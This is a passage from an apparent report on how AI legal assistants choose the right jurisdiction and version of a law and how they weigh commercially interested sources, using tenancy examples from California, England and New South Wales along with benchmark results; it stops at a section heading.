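An assistant can accurately state a law that doesn't apply to the user. In Sydney, national law governs most employment disputes but state law governs tenancies, so an assistant that knows only that the user is in Australia can answer many questions about dismissal, but not one about a rental deposit. Ryan and Hardie point out that renting a home follows different rules in England, Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland, so knowing that a tenant is in the UK isn't enough either. Some questions depend on the city, particularly those about planning, parking or local rent rules.

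Assistants tend to do worse on questions about more local levels of government. *CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with a search tool on 4,097 multiple-choice questions about public services and rules in the United States, Canada and Australia. Average accuracy was 65.6% for national questions, 62.6% for state or provincial ones and 56.7% for local ones. Accuracy varied less between countries, from 63.4% for the United States to 59.1% for Canada. Five people with a search engine and unlimited time averaged 92.7% on a sample of 150 questions.

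The models were released in late 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones would probably score higher, but the causes of the errors may persist. On average, 34.5% of a model's errors occurred when it did not search at all, and another 37.6% when it searched but did not find the official page with the answer. When the researchers supplied that page, the models failed on fewer than 5% of the questions they had previously missed. Most of the errors therefore came from not finding the local rules rather than from misreading them.

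Local administration does not always lower scores by much. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* tests models on questions about SNAP, the US food assistance programme. States usually run SNAP, but in ten of them counties do. The median score was 59.9% for states that run the programme themselves and 57.9% for those that leave it to counties or districts. The county-run group includes California and New York, which probably appear often in training data. Models struggled when the answer depended on a particular office's practice and that practice had not been published online.

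The assistant also needs to know the connecting fact, which is the fact about the user that ties the problem to a place's law. This fact depends on the kind of problem, and the table gives the usual one for some common problems. A contract or a cross-border element can change which place's law applies.

| Problem | Fact that usually decides the place | What the user may mention instead |
|---|---|---|
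| Deposit, rent or eviction | Where the rented home is | Where they live now |
| Wages or dismissal | Where they normally work | Where the employer has its head office |
| Road accident | Where it happened | Where they registered the car |
| Papers from a court | Which court sent them | Their own address |
| Property of someone who has died | Where that person lived, and where any land is | Where the heirs live |

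Neither Wang and Suresh nor Curran and colleagues could measure errors about the connecting fact, because their prompts either left the place out or named it. Real users give partial and misleading clues. If someone writes "I've just moved to Texas and my old landlord won't return my deposit," the law that applies is probably that of the place they left, not Texas.

### One deposit question in three places

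In one scenario from the Curran study, a tenant whose lease has ended is still waiting for the deposit after 45 days and wants to know how long the landlord can keep it. The answer differs between California, England and New South Wales, and not only in the number of days.

In California, section 1950.5(h)(1) of the Civil Code gives the landlord 21 calendar days after the tenant moves out to send an itemised statement of any deductions and return the rest of the deposit. After 45 days the landlord is 24 days late, and the tenant can quote the section in a letter. One model in the study correctly answered 21 days but cited subsection (g)(1), which the lawyers marked as a minor error. The model may have learned an older numbering of the section, but a tenant who copied the citation into a letter would be pointing the landlord to the wrong paragraph.

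In England, a private landlord normally has to protect the deposit in a government-approved scheme. The deadline for repaying it depends on when the two sides agree on the amount or the scheme settles their dispute, rather than on when the tenant leaves. It helps for the assistant to ask first which scheme protects the deposit and whether the landlord has proposed any deductions. If the two sides disagree, the tenant can usually use the scheme's free dispute service instead of going to court.

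In New South Wales people call the deposit a bond, and the landlord does not normally hold it. The landlord or agent lodges it with the state, and the tenant can apply to get it back after the tenancy ends. The tenant's question therefore rests on a mistaken premise, and the most helpful answer explains how to claim the bond.

Suppose an assistant assumes California law applies without saying so. It tells the tenant in Sydney that the landlord is more than three weeks late and should pay at once, when the tenant could have applied to the state for the money. It gives the tenant in London a deadline that does not exist there, and the tenant may never hear about the dispute service. Both answers describe the wrong procedure, so changing the 21-day deadline would not fix them.

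### What to do when the place is missing

Asking the user follow-up questions can improve answers a great deal. In the SNAP test, models averaged 28.2% when they had to answer at once without searching. Giving them only a search tool raised this to 32.7%, letting them only ask follow-up questions raised it to 52.7%, and allowing both raised it to 58.4%. The models could ask about income and household members as well as the state, so knowing the state probably accounts for only part of the gain.

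An assistant can ask for missing details and still be useful in the same reply. Taranukhin and Shwartz give a model answer for a tenant whose landlord won't repair the heating. In it, the assistant offers to explain the usual steps for requesting a repair, and says it needs the location and the date of the tenant's notice before it can state a deadline. This gives the tenant something to do in the meantime and leaves out only the deadline, which could be wrong without those details.

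But models don't reliably ask when they need to. In the New South Wales study, the system chose correctly between answering, asking, declining and referring the user elsewhere in 68% to 69% of cases, and improving the evidence behind its answers hardly changed this. Adding explicit rules for that choice raised the figure to 88.7%, so better retrieval probably won't produce better questions.

Inferring which place's law applies spares the user a question. Language is a poor basis for this, since immigrants and international students often write in a language that doesn't indicate which law governs them. The device's location is better for local matters, but it misleads when someone asks on behalf of a parent abroad.

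Clues in the user's message are usually stronger, because they come from the problem. A named court or tribunal may settle which place's law applies. A sum in pounds suggests the UK, though not which part of it, and a tenant who writes "bond" may well be Australian. An assistant can reasonably act on such clues if it tells the user what it has inferred.

When there are only a few possible answers, the assistant can give all of them in a short reply, and the user can find the one that applies to them. Propel's *AI Models Are Getting Dramatically Better at Complex Policy Questions* gives an example involving SNAP's limits on savings. Earlier models tended to suggest that someone with $10,000 in savings was probably not eligible, which was wrong for most of the country. The best models of the GPT-5 generation answered that it depended on the state, explained that 37 states and the District of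 Columbia had no limit, and listed the 13 states that did.

An answer that sets out a separate branch for each jurisdiction has no room for fifty deposit deadlines, and the assistant may also attach the right rules to the wrong places. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the same facts under the laws of China, California and Germany. In one example, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. Under Chinese law, the contract may depend on a guardian's later approval. In California, the teenager may be able to cancel it, and in Germany, it may need a legal representative's consent before or after the purchase. Models could often pick the correct combination of outcomes from a list but then failed to match each outcome to its jurisdiction when they had to do so separately. An assistant that answers by branches should therefore check each branch against its own source.

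An assistant can also answer for one place and name it. Wang and Suresh recommend stating the assumed scope at the beginning of the response. This suits an AI search summary, which has to answer before the user can reply. "In California, a landlord has 21 days" is much safer than "A landlord has 21 days", because a reader in London can see that the rule is for somewhere else. Naming the place at the end is less effective, since a worried reader may stop reading after the number.

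Stating the place helps only readers who know that the law differs between places and which place's law governs their problem. The tenant who has moved from California to Texas may read "In Texas" and wrongly assume the answer covers the California rental. The assistant should also state the fact that determines which law applies, as in "This applies if the home you rented was in Texas."

### Assistants that serve one place

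Some courts and legal charities avoid most of these choices by building an assistant for a single jurisdiction. The Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)* covers only probate in Alaska, the process by which a court authorises someone to distribute a dead person's property. It draws only on the court's own web pages, links to the ones it used and does not answer questions about other states' laws. The court released it in January 2026 after repeated delays, according to the Court Leader's Advantage Podcast (2026).

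People's Law School's *Beagle+* is a broader assistant that answers questions about everyday legal problems in British Columbia. It draws its answers from the organisation's own websites, which volunteer lawyers review. It runs on a general model, GPT-5.4, so the restriction to one province comes from the material and instructions the organisation supplies.

A narrow scope lets people check the material an assistant uses. According to the Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI as a Gateway to Justice*, staff working on AVA turned the court's guidance into question-and-answer pairs. They reviewed the material after a 91-query trial in which the chatbot inferred incorrect legal principles. This takes more staff time than Beagle+, which updates its material automatically from the websites and costs under $200 a month to run.

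People's Law School's *How to test a GenAI chatbot* (2025) describes how three lawyers rated Beagle+ on 42 difficult questions from real people. They called an answer safe if it was legally accurate on points that affect someone's rights or next steps. An early version with GPT-3.5 gave 35 safe answers. The last version in the published test, from November 2023, gave 41 safe answers and one very unsafe answer. This is good for a model of that age, although 42 questions are too few to show how often rare, dangerous errors occur.

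The questions came from the organisation's own users, so the test provides little evidence about how the assistant handles people outside its area. Someone in Alberta can find Beagle+ through a search engine and receive a correct answer about British Columbia law. A local user's problem may also belong elsewhere. An Alaskan whose mother died in Oregon may ask AVA how to start probate, when the main case probably belongs in Oregon. An assistant that covers only one place still has to check the fact that connects the problem to a place, and it should tell the user when the problem falls outside its area.

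Once the assistant knows the place, it can ask about other facts. According to the Cyberjustice Laboratory, when someone asks AVA whether they need to go to court, it asks about the type of probate, the value of the estate and the documents. General assistants could get some of the same benefit by sending users to a local tool like AVA once they know the place, though most places probably don't have one.

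### Privacy, effort and users who cannot say

Asking where a user lives means asking for personal information, but the assistant seldom needs much of it. A state is usually enough for a deposit deadline, and a city is enough for a local rent rule. A street address is rarely needed. The Alaska Court System tells users not to give AVA their name or address, and it keeps transcripts that outside organisations may help to audit. People's Law School's *People's Law wins innovation award* (2026) describes Beagle+ as anonymous. Both services can do without identifying details partly because the user's jurisdiction is already settled.

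Asking users for their location also respects their privacy more than looking it up without telling them. They can see what information is being requested, and can give a less precise answer or refuse. This matters most to people who have reason to hide where they live, such as someone who has left a violent partner. If a user lives in a small town, even the town's name combined with the facts of a dispute could identify them.

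Questions also take effort to answer. Wang and Suresh warn that frequent requests for clarification may burden newcomers who don't yet know the local legal terms. A person with an eviction notice may give up if the assistant replies with a long list of questions. *LexPilot* (2026), a test of how models advise laypeople on Chinese civil cases, instructs the model to ask about only one missing point at a time and to explain briefly why that point matters to the court. This rule concerns the facts of a case, but it works equally well for questions about place: "Which state was the flat in? Each state sets its own deadline."

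Many users can't say which law governs them, and asking "What is your jurisdiction?" leaves them to answer a legal question. The assistant should ask in ordinary words for the fact that ties their problem to a place, then work out the jurisdiction itself. People usually know where they rented a home or where they work. If they have received official papers, the assistant can ask them to read out the name of the court or agency, which is often at the top.

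Sometimes the facts don't settle which place's law applies. A person may work from home in one state for an employer in another, or buy something online under a contract that names a foreign law. The assistant should explain which places' laws might apply and what the choice depends on. If a deadline may be close, the assistant should give the earliest one that could apply, explain that this date is a precaution, and suggest a free local source of help. Acting on the earliest deadline is usually safe for an appeal or a reply to a court, but less safe when a claim can be made too early, as with some claims for the return of a deposit.

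The rules on unauthorized practice of law determine whether tailoring an answer to the user's jurisdiction counts as legal advice. Those rules don't justify leaving the jurisdiction vague, because a general answer based on one state's law without identifying the state is no safer for the reader.

### A rule for deciding

Asking every time would waste the user's patience, and never asking leads to confident answers about the wrong place. An assistant can decide as follows:

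1. If the answer would be the same in every place the user could plausibly mean, answer without asking. Explaining what a word means or making a letter more polite rarely depends on the jurisdiction.
2. If the conversation already contains the connecting fact, use it. Look up the law for that place and level of government, and name the place in the same sentence as the rule.
3. If the fact is missing and a consequential claim depends on it, give whatever help holds everywhere, then ask one plain question about that fact. Don't state a deadline, right or remedy as the user's own until they reply.
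4. If only a few answers are possible, give them all with their places and check each against its own source. This can replace the question.
5. If the user can't reply, or the assistant has only indirect clues, begin with the assumed place and the condition that makes it apply, such as "If the home was in England".
6. If the user doesn't know, or more than one law might apply, explain what decides the matter, give the earliest deadline that could apply where acting early does no harm, and name a local service that can settle it.

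The third step applies to the tenant who has waited 45 days. The assistant can suggest gathering the tenancy agreement, the record of payment and any photographs of the home, and then ask where the home was.

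## Whether the law cited was in force on the date that matters

After an assistant identifies the jurisdiction whose law governs a problem, it still has to choose a version of that law. Legislatures amend and repeal rules and courts overturn them, so the same section of a statute can lead to different answers in different years. An answer that relies on the wrong version fails the currency condition of legal warrant.

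### The interval and the date to test

Each version of a rule is in force from the day it takes effect until a later version replaces it or the legislature repeals it. Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, give the example of France's standard corporate tax rate, which was 33⅓% in 2018, 31% in 2019, 28% in 2020, 26.5% in 2021 and 25% from 2022. A company disputing its 2018 tax needs the 33⅓% rate and one asking about 2023 needs the 25% rate, but both would cite article 219 of the tax code.

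The relevant law is often the law in force when the event behind the problem happened, such as an accident, a dismissal or a notice, rather than the law in force today. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) describe a German tenant who objects by email on 20 February 2025 to the landlord's termination of the tenancy. Since 1 January 2025, the German Civil Code has allowed such objections in "text form", which includes email. Before that it required a signed document, so the same email sent in December 2024 would have been invalid. If the dispute reaches a court in 2027, the court will still need to apply the rule in force on the day the tenant sent the email.

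Under the principle lawyers call non-retroactivity, new law normally does not apply to earlier events, but there are exceptions. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* that a newer provision may apply to earlier events to fill a gap in the old law or to protect people's rights better. Legislatures also write transitional rules for people who are partway through a process when the law changes.

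### Five dates that are easy to confuse

A page about a new law may show several dates, and the assistant has a training date too. The table uses as its example the Renters' Rights Act 2025, which ended "no-fault" eviction notices for private tenants in England. The landlord's notice and the model in the table are invented.

| Date | What happens on it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Enactment | The legislature finishes making the law | 2025, when the Act received Royal Assent |
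| Commencement | A provision takes effect | 1 May 2026, for the end of no-fault notices |
| User's event | Something happens that gives rise to the problem | A landlord gives notice on 20 April 2026 |
| Last review | The publisher checks or changes the page | 1 August 2026, for a government guide |
| Training cut-off | The model's training text ends | December 2025 |

Which version of a law applies normally depends on when the user's event happened and when the law came into force, not when it was enacted, because a law can take effect months or years later. The government's *Implementing Renters Rights Act 2025 roadmap* explains that landlords, tenants and councils needed time to prepare. Parts of the same Act can also come into force on different dates. For the 2025 Act, Shelter, a housing charity, lists 27 December 2025 for new council powers to investigate landlords and 1 May 2026 for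 the end of no-fault notices.

A page's review date and a model's training cut-off show only whether each could reflect a change in the law. The government guide in the table, *Notices of possession served before 1 May 2026* (2026), is written for tenants. The government rewrote it on 1 August 2026, the day after a deadline for landlords passed.

### Two tenants with the same eviction notice

Section 21 of the Housing Act 1988 let a private landlord in England end a common type of tenancy without giving a reason. The landlord had to give at least two months' notice and, if the tenant stayed, ask a court for a possession order. The government's guide *Repossessing your privately rented property after 1 May 2026* confirms that Part 1 of the new Act came into force on 1 May 2026 and that private landlords can no longer use section 21.

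Under transitional rules described in the government's *Giving notice of possession to tenants before 1 May 2026*, a landlord who had given a valid section 21 notice by 30 April 2026 could still take it to court until 31 July 2026 or the end of the notice's own time limit (usually six months), whichever came first. If the landlord asked the court to issue a claim by 31 July, the case continues until the proceedings end.

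Suppose a tenant in Leeds and a tenant in Bristol each received a section 21 notice on 20 April 2026. On 10 August both ask an assistant whether they have to leave.

The Leeds landlord applied to the court on 28 July, and the court's papers have just arrived. The landlord still needs no reason. The tenant has 14 days to return a defence form. If the landlord used the "accelerated" procedure, which usually involves no hearing, that form is probably the tenant's only chance to contest the claim. The tenant may have a good defence. The notice is invalid if, for example, the landlord took a deposit, failed to protect it in an approved scheme and did not return it before giving notice. The assistant should explain the 14 days first, then point the tenant to free help, such as the Housing Loss Prevention Advice Service. If it says only that section 21 no longer exists, the tenant may ignore the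 papers and lose the home.

The Bristol landlord has not applied to the court, and it is now too late to do so with this notice. To evict the tenant, the landlord would have to start again with a section 8 notice, which requires a legal reason such as rent arrears. An assistant that repeats the old rule might lead this tenant to move out unnecessarily.

Both tenants' notices have the same date, so to tell their cases apart the assistant also has to ask whether the landlord has gone to court, and when. The date of the question matters too, because the Bristol landlord could still have applied on 10 July.

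Several other facts would change the answers:

- If the landlord gave the notice on or after 1 May 2026, section 21 was no longer available at all.
- If the landlord is a registered provider of social housing, such as many housing associations, the changes do not apply until 2027 at the earliest.
- If it was a section 8 notice for rent arrears and the tenant was in a "breathing space" (temporary legal protection from creditors), the landlord may have had eight weeks from the end of that protection to apply, even if that ran past 31 July.

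Almost all existing private tenancies moved to the new system on 1 May, according to *Renters' Rights Act*, a guide from the National Residential Landlords Association. But a tenancy stays under the old system while a court case based on a valid old notice continues. If the court dismisses the Leeds landlord's claim, that tenancy will move to the new system that day.

Some defences depend on even earlier dates. A landlord who took an unlawful fee had to repay it before using section 21. The tenants' guide, *Notices of possession served before 1 May 2026*, refers to whether the fee was lawful when the landlord charged it, which may have been years before the notice.

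### How outdated law gets into an answer

The simplest cause of outdated answers is the model's training data. A model whose training ended in December 2025 learned from decades of text in which section 21 was in force. It may also have learned that the rule was about to change, but not how the government's guidance would explain the change afterwards. Unless the model searches, it has no way to correct what it learned.

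Successive versions of a statute often differ by one number, so a search system that looks for similar text can hardly tell them apart. An old page that explains a rule clearly may also rank above a short notice of the rule's repeal. A recent date, meanwhile, can make a page look more relevant than it is. Prior and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers added invented publication dates to passages without changing the text, and language models moved the passages with newer dates up the ranking. A firm that updates the date on an old article may therefore move an outdated rule up the search results.

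An official page can go out of date while its address stays the same. Before the August rewrite, the tenants' guide told readers that their landlord "can usually only apply to court until 31 July 2026". If a search system stored the page in July, when that was accurate, and served the copy in August, the Bristol tenant could read it as a warning that a claim might still come. A Wolverhampton Council page describes the end of section 21 in the future tense, which was right in April but became misleading in May.

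Pages about future law can cause the reverse error, in which a system applies a law before it is in force. The government published *Giving notice to evict tenants* before the Act took effect, to help landlords prepare. The page's opening gives the start date and sends readers elsewhere for the current law. Further down, it states flatly that landlords "will not be able to use a section 21 notice". A system that cuts pages into passages could retrieve that sentence without the opening and apply the ban in March 2026. Cymbler and colleagues call this error future-law leakage. Their collection of French tax law contains versions that will not take effect until 2031.

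An assistant can also merge two versions of a law. FindLaw, a legal information website, suggests that Google's AI Overview might read a 2018 statute and the 2026 law that replaced it, then blend them into a "consensus" answer. The error is plausible, but FindLaw presents it as a hypothetical and cites no user who received such an answer, so the example doesn't show how often it happens.

Finally, a rule can stop applying while its text stays the same. Taranukhin and Shwartz's time-related failures include using rules that have been overruled or stayed (suspended by a court, often while a case continues). *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) points out that a court or agency decision can suspend, alter or end a provision without amending it. The start and end dates in a statute database may then still show the provision as current, so an assistant also has to look for the decision and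 find out whom it covers.

### What researchers have measured

Prior and colleagues ran the test closest to a layperson's problem. They built 312 questions on German law in which an amendment changes the correct answer, and legal experts checked each one. For 115 questions, the amendment came after the models' training ended. Another 113 depended on an older version of a single provision, and the rest combined several provisions. The table shows how often the models reached the correct outcome on the first two sets. Ranges in the table cover the results from two ways of retrieving text after filtering it by date.

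| Model | Law that applied | From memory | Web search | Text filtered by date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Amended after training | 40.0% | 47.0% | 83.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Amended after training | 24.3% | 63.5% | 83.5–87.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Older version | 49.6% | 46.9% | 72.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Older version | 35.4% | 63.7% | 78.8–81.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Older version | 37.2% | 39.8% | 44.2–50.4% |

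Many of the questions had a yes-or-no answer, so guessing would have been right about half the time. On questions about the amended law, GPT-5.1 did worse than that when answering from memory and never declined to answer, which suggests that it was confidently applying the repealed rule. No answer from memory in that set had fully correct reasoning.

Web search did not reliably fix the problem. It helped Claude a good deal but did not help GPT-5.2, and it worked better for recent events. On the questions about older versions, average scores with web search were 0.20 to 0.24 points higher (on a scale from 0 to 1) when the event came after October 2014 than when it came before. A general search engine probably finds the current text first. Newer models search more skilfully, so these results may understate what a leading assistant can do today. But every model has a training cut-off, so its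 memory will not include an amendment made last month.

Huang and colleagues found a strong bias towards newer law in the nine AI models they tested. China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021, but courts still applied them to many earlier events. The researchers gave the models the facts and claims from court judgments issued between 2022 and 2024, asked which provisions applied, and compared the answers with the provisions the courts had cited. Every model scored above 70% when the new Code governed and below 25% when the older law did. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of the errors came from citing the Code where an older statute applied.

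The models had the relevant knowledge but failed to use it when they read a case. In separate quizzes, they could usually tell whether a provision came from the Code or an older statute (88% to 100% correct), and they scored above 80% on the rules about when each applied. Their scores on the cases exaggerate the practical harm, because the Code kept much of the older law's content, and some of the errors would have changed the citation but not the outcome.

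The German and Chinese results are consistent if the direction of the error depends on when the model's training ended. A model tends to miss a legal change made after its training, but may apply a change it knows about to events that happened before the change. Most laypeople ask about recent events, so the first error is probably more common for them. The second matters for old debts, inheritances and tenancies that began long ago, and for anyone covered by a transitional rule.

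Judgments raise a similar problem, because a later court can overrule them. In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) gave five models the full text of US Supreme Court decisions that had overruled earlier ones, 236 pairs in total, and asked which cases each decision had overruled. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, named them all correctly 73% of the time. GPT-5 did so 71% of the time overall, but only 35% for decisions before 1882. When given the names of both cases and asked whether one had overruled the other, GPT-5 wrongly answered no 55 times. Current models would probably do better, and few tenants need nineteenth-century cases, but the result still suggests that an assistant shouldn't rely on its own reading alone to decide whether a case is good law. Lawyers use citators, services that record how later courts have treated each judgment,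 and an assistant can use one too.

These studies show that errors involving outdated law are common when someone looks for them, and that supplying the right text removes most of them. None of the studies used real conversations with laypeople, so they don't show how often the public receives outdated law.

### Finding the version that applies

The simplest remedy is a reminder to check dates. Huang and colleagues instructed the models to consider when the events happened and whether new law applied retroactively, without saying which version of the law to choose. On the cases governed by older law, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 13% to 50% and GPT-5.4's from 24% to 42%. Claude Opus 4.6 improved only from 1% to 11%, so developers should test the effect on their own model. Giving models more time to reason, without the reminder, did not reliably help.

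The assistant also needs the date of the event. As with place, it should ask in ordinary words, such as "What date is on the notice?" or "When did your employer tell you?" A tenant may not know which event counts, so the assistant has to work that out from the law before asking. For an English section 21 notice, it also needs to know about the court claim. If the tenant has court papers, asking once for the dates on them may settle the matter.

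Once the assistant knows the date, it can search a point-in-time database, which stores every version of a rule with its start and end dates. France's official service, Légifrance, is one example. Cymbler and colleagues used it to test eleven models on 209 questions about past tax rules. The models got 3.0% right from memory and 2.7% with only the current text. They got 98.3% right when a system found the version for the date in the question. The two low figures are partly due to the study's design, because the researchers kept only questions that every model had failed from memory, and the current text lacked the answer to all but one. The high figure is more informative, although the questions were easier to look up than a layperson's would be, because each gave a date and 84% gave the article number.

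Models find it much harder to recall which version of a law applied than to check a version they are given. *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on Chinese statutes. The best could name the version in force on a given date about 61% of the time. When the question named a version and asked whether it was in force on that date, the best score was about 93%. The strongest models counted the days between two events correctly in about 98% of cases but were much less reliable at deciding whether a legal time limit had expired, so arithmetic is seldom the problem. An assistant should fetch the rule with its dates and check that the user's event falls between them before counting any days.

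Filtering by date can still return the wrong law if the assistant picks the wrong event. In the English example, a filter set to 20 April 2026 returns section 21 for both tenants, and one set to 10 August shows that it is no longer in force. Each result is wrong for one of the tenants. Transitional rules determine which law applies to each tenant, and legislatures often put them in the amending Act rather than in the statute it changes. When an assistant finds that a rule changed near the date of the user's event, it should search separately for the transitional rules.

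The answer should then give both the date for which the law holds and the date the assistant checked it, as in "This was the rule for notices given on 20 April 2026. I checked the government's guidance on 10 August." The user can compare the first date with their own papers and use the second to judge whether the answer may be out of date. An assistant that answers from memory can't honestly give the second date.

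If the assistant can't confirm that a rule is current, it should withhold the consequential claim and still help with the rest. It can say what the rule was when its source was last reviewed, explain that it couldn't confirm whether the rule has changed, and name an official page or advice service where the user can check. Better sources reduce the need for this. In the German test, Claude Opus 4.5 declined to answer 25 of the 113 questions about older versions when it had no sources, and at most one when it had text filtered by date.

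### When the official text is behind

Official texts are sometimes out of date too. Most people read statutes in consolidated form, in which an editor has merged the amendments into the original text, which takes time. The UK's official site, legislation.gov.uk, warns readers about amendments that its editors have not yet added. Prior and colleagues found that Germany has no public, legally authoritative, machine-readable database of past consolidated statutes. They instead used buzer.de, a private website with unofficial texts.

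Even an up-to-date statute may not contain the figure a user needs. Cymbler and colleagues dropped four questions about a limit on the price of property per square metre, because the government adjusts that limit for inflation every year and publishes the new figure in administrative guidance. Many benefit rates and court fees work similarly.

These gaps are a reason to check more than one official source, and they don't make a model's memory or an undated article any safer. An assistant can treat a consolidated text as reliable up to the date its editors give, then search for later amendments and court decisions. This is too much work for every sentence, but reasonable for a deadline or a right to stay in a home, especially soon after a reform. Where a court may have suspended a rule, *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* recommends that a system either rely on an authoritative statement of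 the effect or flag the point as needing legal interpretation.

Sources may still disagree by a day. Higgs LLP's *Renters' Rights Act 2025* tells landlords that many of them will need to start proceedings "by 1 August 2026", but it also describes the rule as three months beginning on 1 May, which would end on 31 July. The government's guide also gives 31 July as the last day. An assistant advising a landlord in July should have given the earlier date. If a landlord applied on 1 August, the assistant should tell the tenant to answer the court papers on time and raise the late application as a defence, because ignoring even a late claim would be risky.

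## When the source of a legal rule has something to sell

A page can state the law correctly for the reader's jurisdiction and date and still come from someone who gains from what the reader does next. Higgs LLP's guide to the Renters' Rights Act tells landlords when to start court proceedings, and a landlord who has to start them soon is a possible client. This doesn't make the guide wrong, but a firm that could be hired for the proceedings has less reason to explain how a landlord could settle without a lawyer.

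Source interest is the publisher's stake in what the reader believes or does next. Because it is a fact about the publisher, an assistant can often identify it without knowing whether the page is correct.

### Interest is not error, bias or lack of authority

Publishers with nothing to gain also make errors, as New York City's chatbot did on housing vouchers. Bias is a slant in the text, which can appear in a post by a blogger with nothing to sell and be absent from the page of a law firm seeking clients. Authority belongs to the law, so a section of the housing code keeps its legal force when a law firm copies it onto its website.

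Checking each claim for legal warrant will not reveal whether a source's commercial interest has skewed an answer. Taranukhin and Shwartz propose that auditors label each source's type and compare the legal force an answer gives it with its actual force in the relevant jurisdiction. This would expose an answer that presents a firm's article as the law, but it would miss an accurate, correctly labelled answer that sends a tenant to a solicitor when a free scheme would have done. The check covers only the claims an answer makes, so it would not detect that the free scheme was left out.

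Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search*, define a test for one kind of missing sentence, the one that tells the reader about the publisher's interest. An auditor takes one question, one source and one answer, and makes four yes-or-no judgments:

- **I:** the source has a relationship that bears on the question.
- **A:** the answer adopts the source's claim.
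- **M:** the relationship affects how a reader should interpret that claim.
- **D:** the answer discloses the relationship.

The answer has a material omission if I, A and M are all yes and D is no.

A solicitor's page might give the deadline for a deposit claim and advise readers to instruct a solicitor. If an answer repeats the advice without saying who gave it, it omits something relevant, because the firm may gain business from that advice. If the answer repeats only the deadline, and the statute contains the same deadline, there is no omission, because the firm's interest makes no difference to how anyone should read it. A publisher's commercial status is therefore not a fault in itself.

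If the auditor can't settle one of the four judgments, the result stays unresolved, so failing to find a commercial tie does not count as proof of independence. Zhou and colleagues have shown only that their software applies the rule correctly to all 81 combinations of yes, no and unknown. Nobody has yet tested whether people can reliably make these judgments about real answers.

### Who gains, and from what

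The table gives the main forms of source interest. The last column lists what a publisher has little reason to mention, though its pages may mention it anyway.

| Publisher | What it gains | What it has little reason to mention |
|---|---|---|
| A law firm looking for clients | A fee | Free advice, court forms for people without lawyers, doing nothing |
| A body that acts for one side, such as landlords, tenants, insurers or claimants | Better outcomes for that side | The other side's rights and defences |
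| A company that sells forms, or sells readers' details to law firms as "leads" | A sale or a commission | The free official form |
| A government body in a dispute with the reader | Payment, or an end to the dispute | Grounds for challenging its decision |

A source can take a side without selling anything. Shelter doesn't charge tenants, but it campaigns for them, and the National Residential Landlords Association represents landlords. Both are good sources on the Renters' Rights Act, and they agree on when its main change took effect. Agreement on a rule between publishers with opposite interests is better evidence than agreement between two firms' pages written for the same side.

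For *Can you trust AI?*, the British consumer organisation Which? asked AI tools how to claim a tax refund. ChatGPT and Perplexity both linked to premium refund companies while discussing the tax office's free tool. According to Which?, these companies are notorious for high fees, and some have reportedly submitted fraudulent claims. Because the assistants presented the paid and free services side by side, a reader could take them for equals and pay for a service they didn't need.

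A government body's interest is easier to miss because its pages are official. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) rated AI assistants' citations and gave full marks to one in an answer about a bill from the IRS, the US tax authority. The citation was to the IRS's own page on delaying collection, and it supported a sentence that listed paying in full, paying by instalments, offering a reduced sum and asking for a delay. No source is better for those procedures. But someone who thinks the bill is wrong needs to know how to dispute it, and the IRS is the other party in that dispute.

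### The argument for discounting interested sources

The case for giving such pages less weight has four steps:

1. What a publisher stands to gain influences what it selects and stresses.
2. Pages meant to win clients are therefore likely to leave out options that earn the firm nothing.
3. Readers can allow for this if they see who published a page, but an AI summary hides the publisher.
4. The assistant should therefore make the allowance for them.

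Each of the first three steps has some evidence behind it and a serious reply.

### What firms choose to stress

The most direct evidence comes from *AI as the New Front Door to Legal Services*, a commentary by Cook in the Digest of the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*. Cook runs a business that advises law firms on marketing. Cook reviewed fifty US law firm websites and picked out pages from each that were likely to answer a common question, such as how to file for divorce in a particular state. Cook then searched on a mobile phone and noted which pages Google's AI Overview cited.

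Many of the firms' pages buried the answer under long introductions or marketing language about stress, uncertainty and the value of hiring a lawyer. Many pages aimed at a particular city contained little more than the city's name and a prompt to contact the firm. Cook gives no counts, so the review can't show how common either problem is.

Some marketing advice would make the effect stronger. *AI Overviews in Legal (Australia, 2026)* (2026), a report by DNHQ, a marketing agency that sells to law firms, advises firms to stop competing with legal aid sites on explanations of the law and to write instead for people who have read the legal aid page and wonder whether they really need a lawyer. Law firms are probably less neutral on that question than on any other.

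One reply is that lawyers are not allowed to mislead. *AI Search Visibility for Law Firms* explains that the American Bar Association's Model Rule 7.1 forbids false or misleading communications about a lawyer or the lawyer's services. The rule also covers omissions that make a statement as a whole materially misleading. States have their own versions. A firm that invents a deadline to frighten readers into calling would therefore risk discipline, unlike an anonymous blogger.

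But the rule forbids misleading statements and does not require a complete list of options. A page that explains deposit law correctly and ends with the firm's phone number probably complies, even if it never mentions a free dispute scheme. The rule governs lawyers, so it may not apply to a company that only sells forms or leads. It also has little effect on what happens to a page after publication. Cook thinks regulators are unlikely to hold firms responsible for every way a search engine paraphrases their pages.

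Legal specialists rated company pages below news as sources on law, even though firm pages can also be defended as the work of qualified people. Seo and colleagues had ten specialists rate how suitable different types of publisher are, and the resulting scale gives official sources 5 out of 5, news 3, company pages 2, and forums and personal blogs 1. The explanation given for the 2 is that company pages have professional accountability but also "client-acquisition incentives".

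An assistant also can't safely assume that a lawyer wrote the page. Cook found that a substantial share of firms' blogs and guides had no lawyer's name, no statement that a lawyer had reviewed them, and no citations to statutes or official sources. AI may have written some of them. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that a detection tool classified about 16% of the distinct sources cited by four AI search engines as AI-generated. The questions put to the search engines were about politics, health and the environment, so the share for law could be higher or lower.

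### What firms leave out

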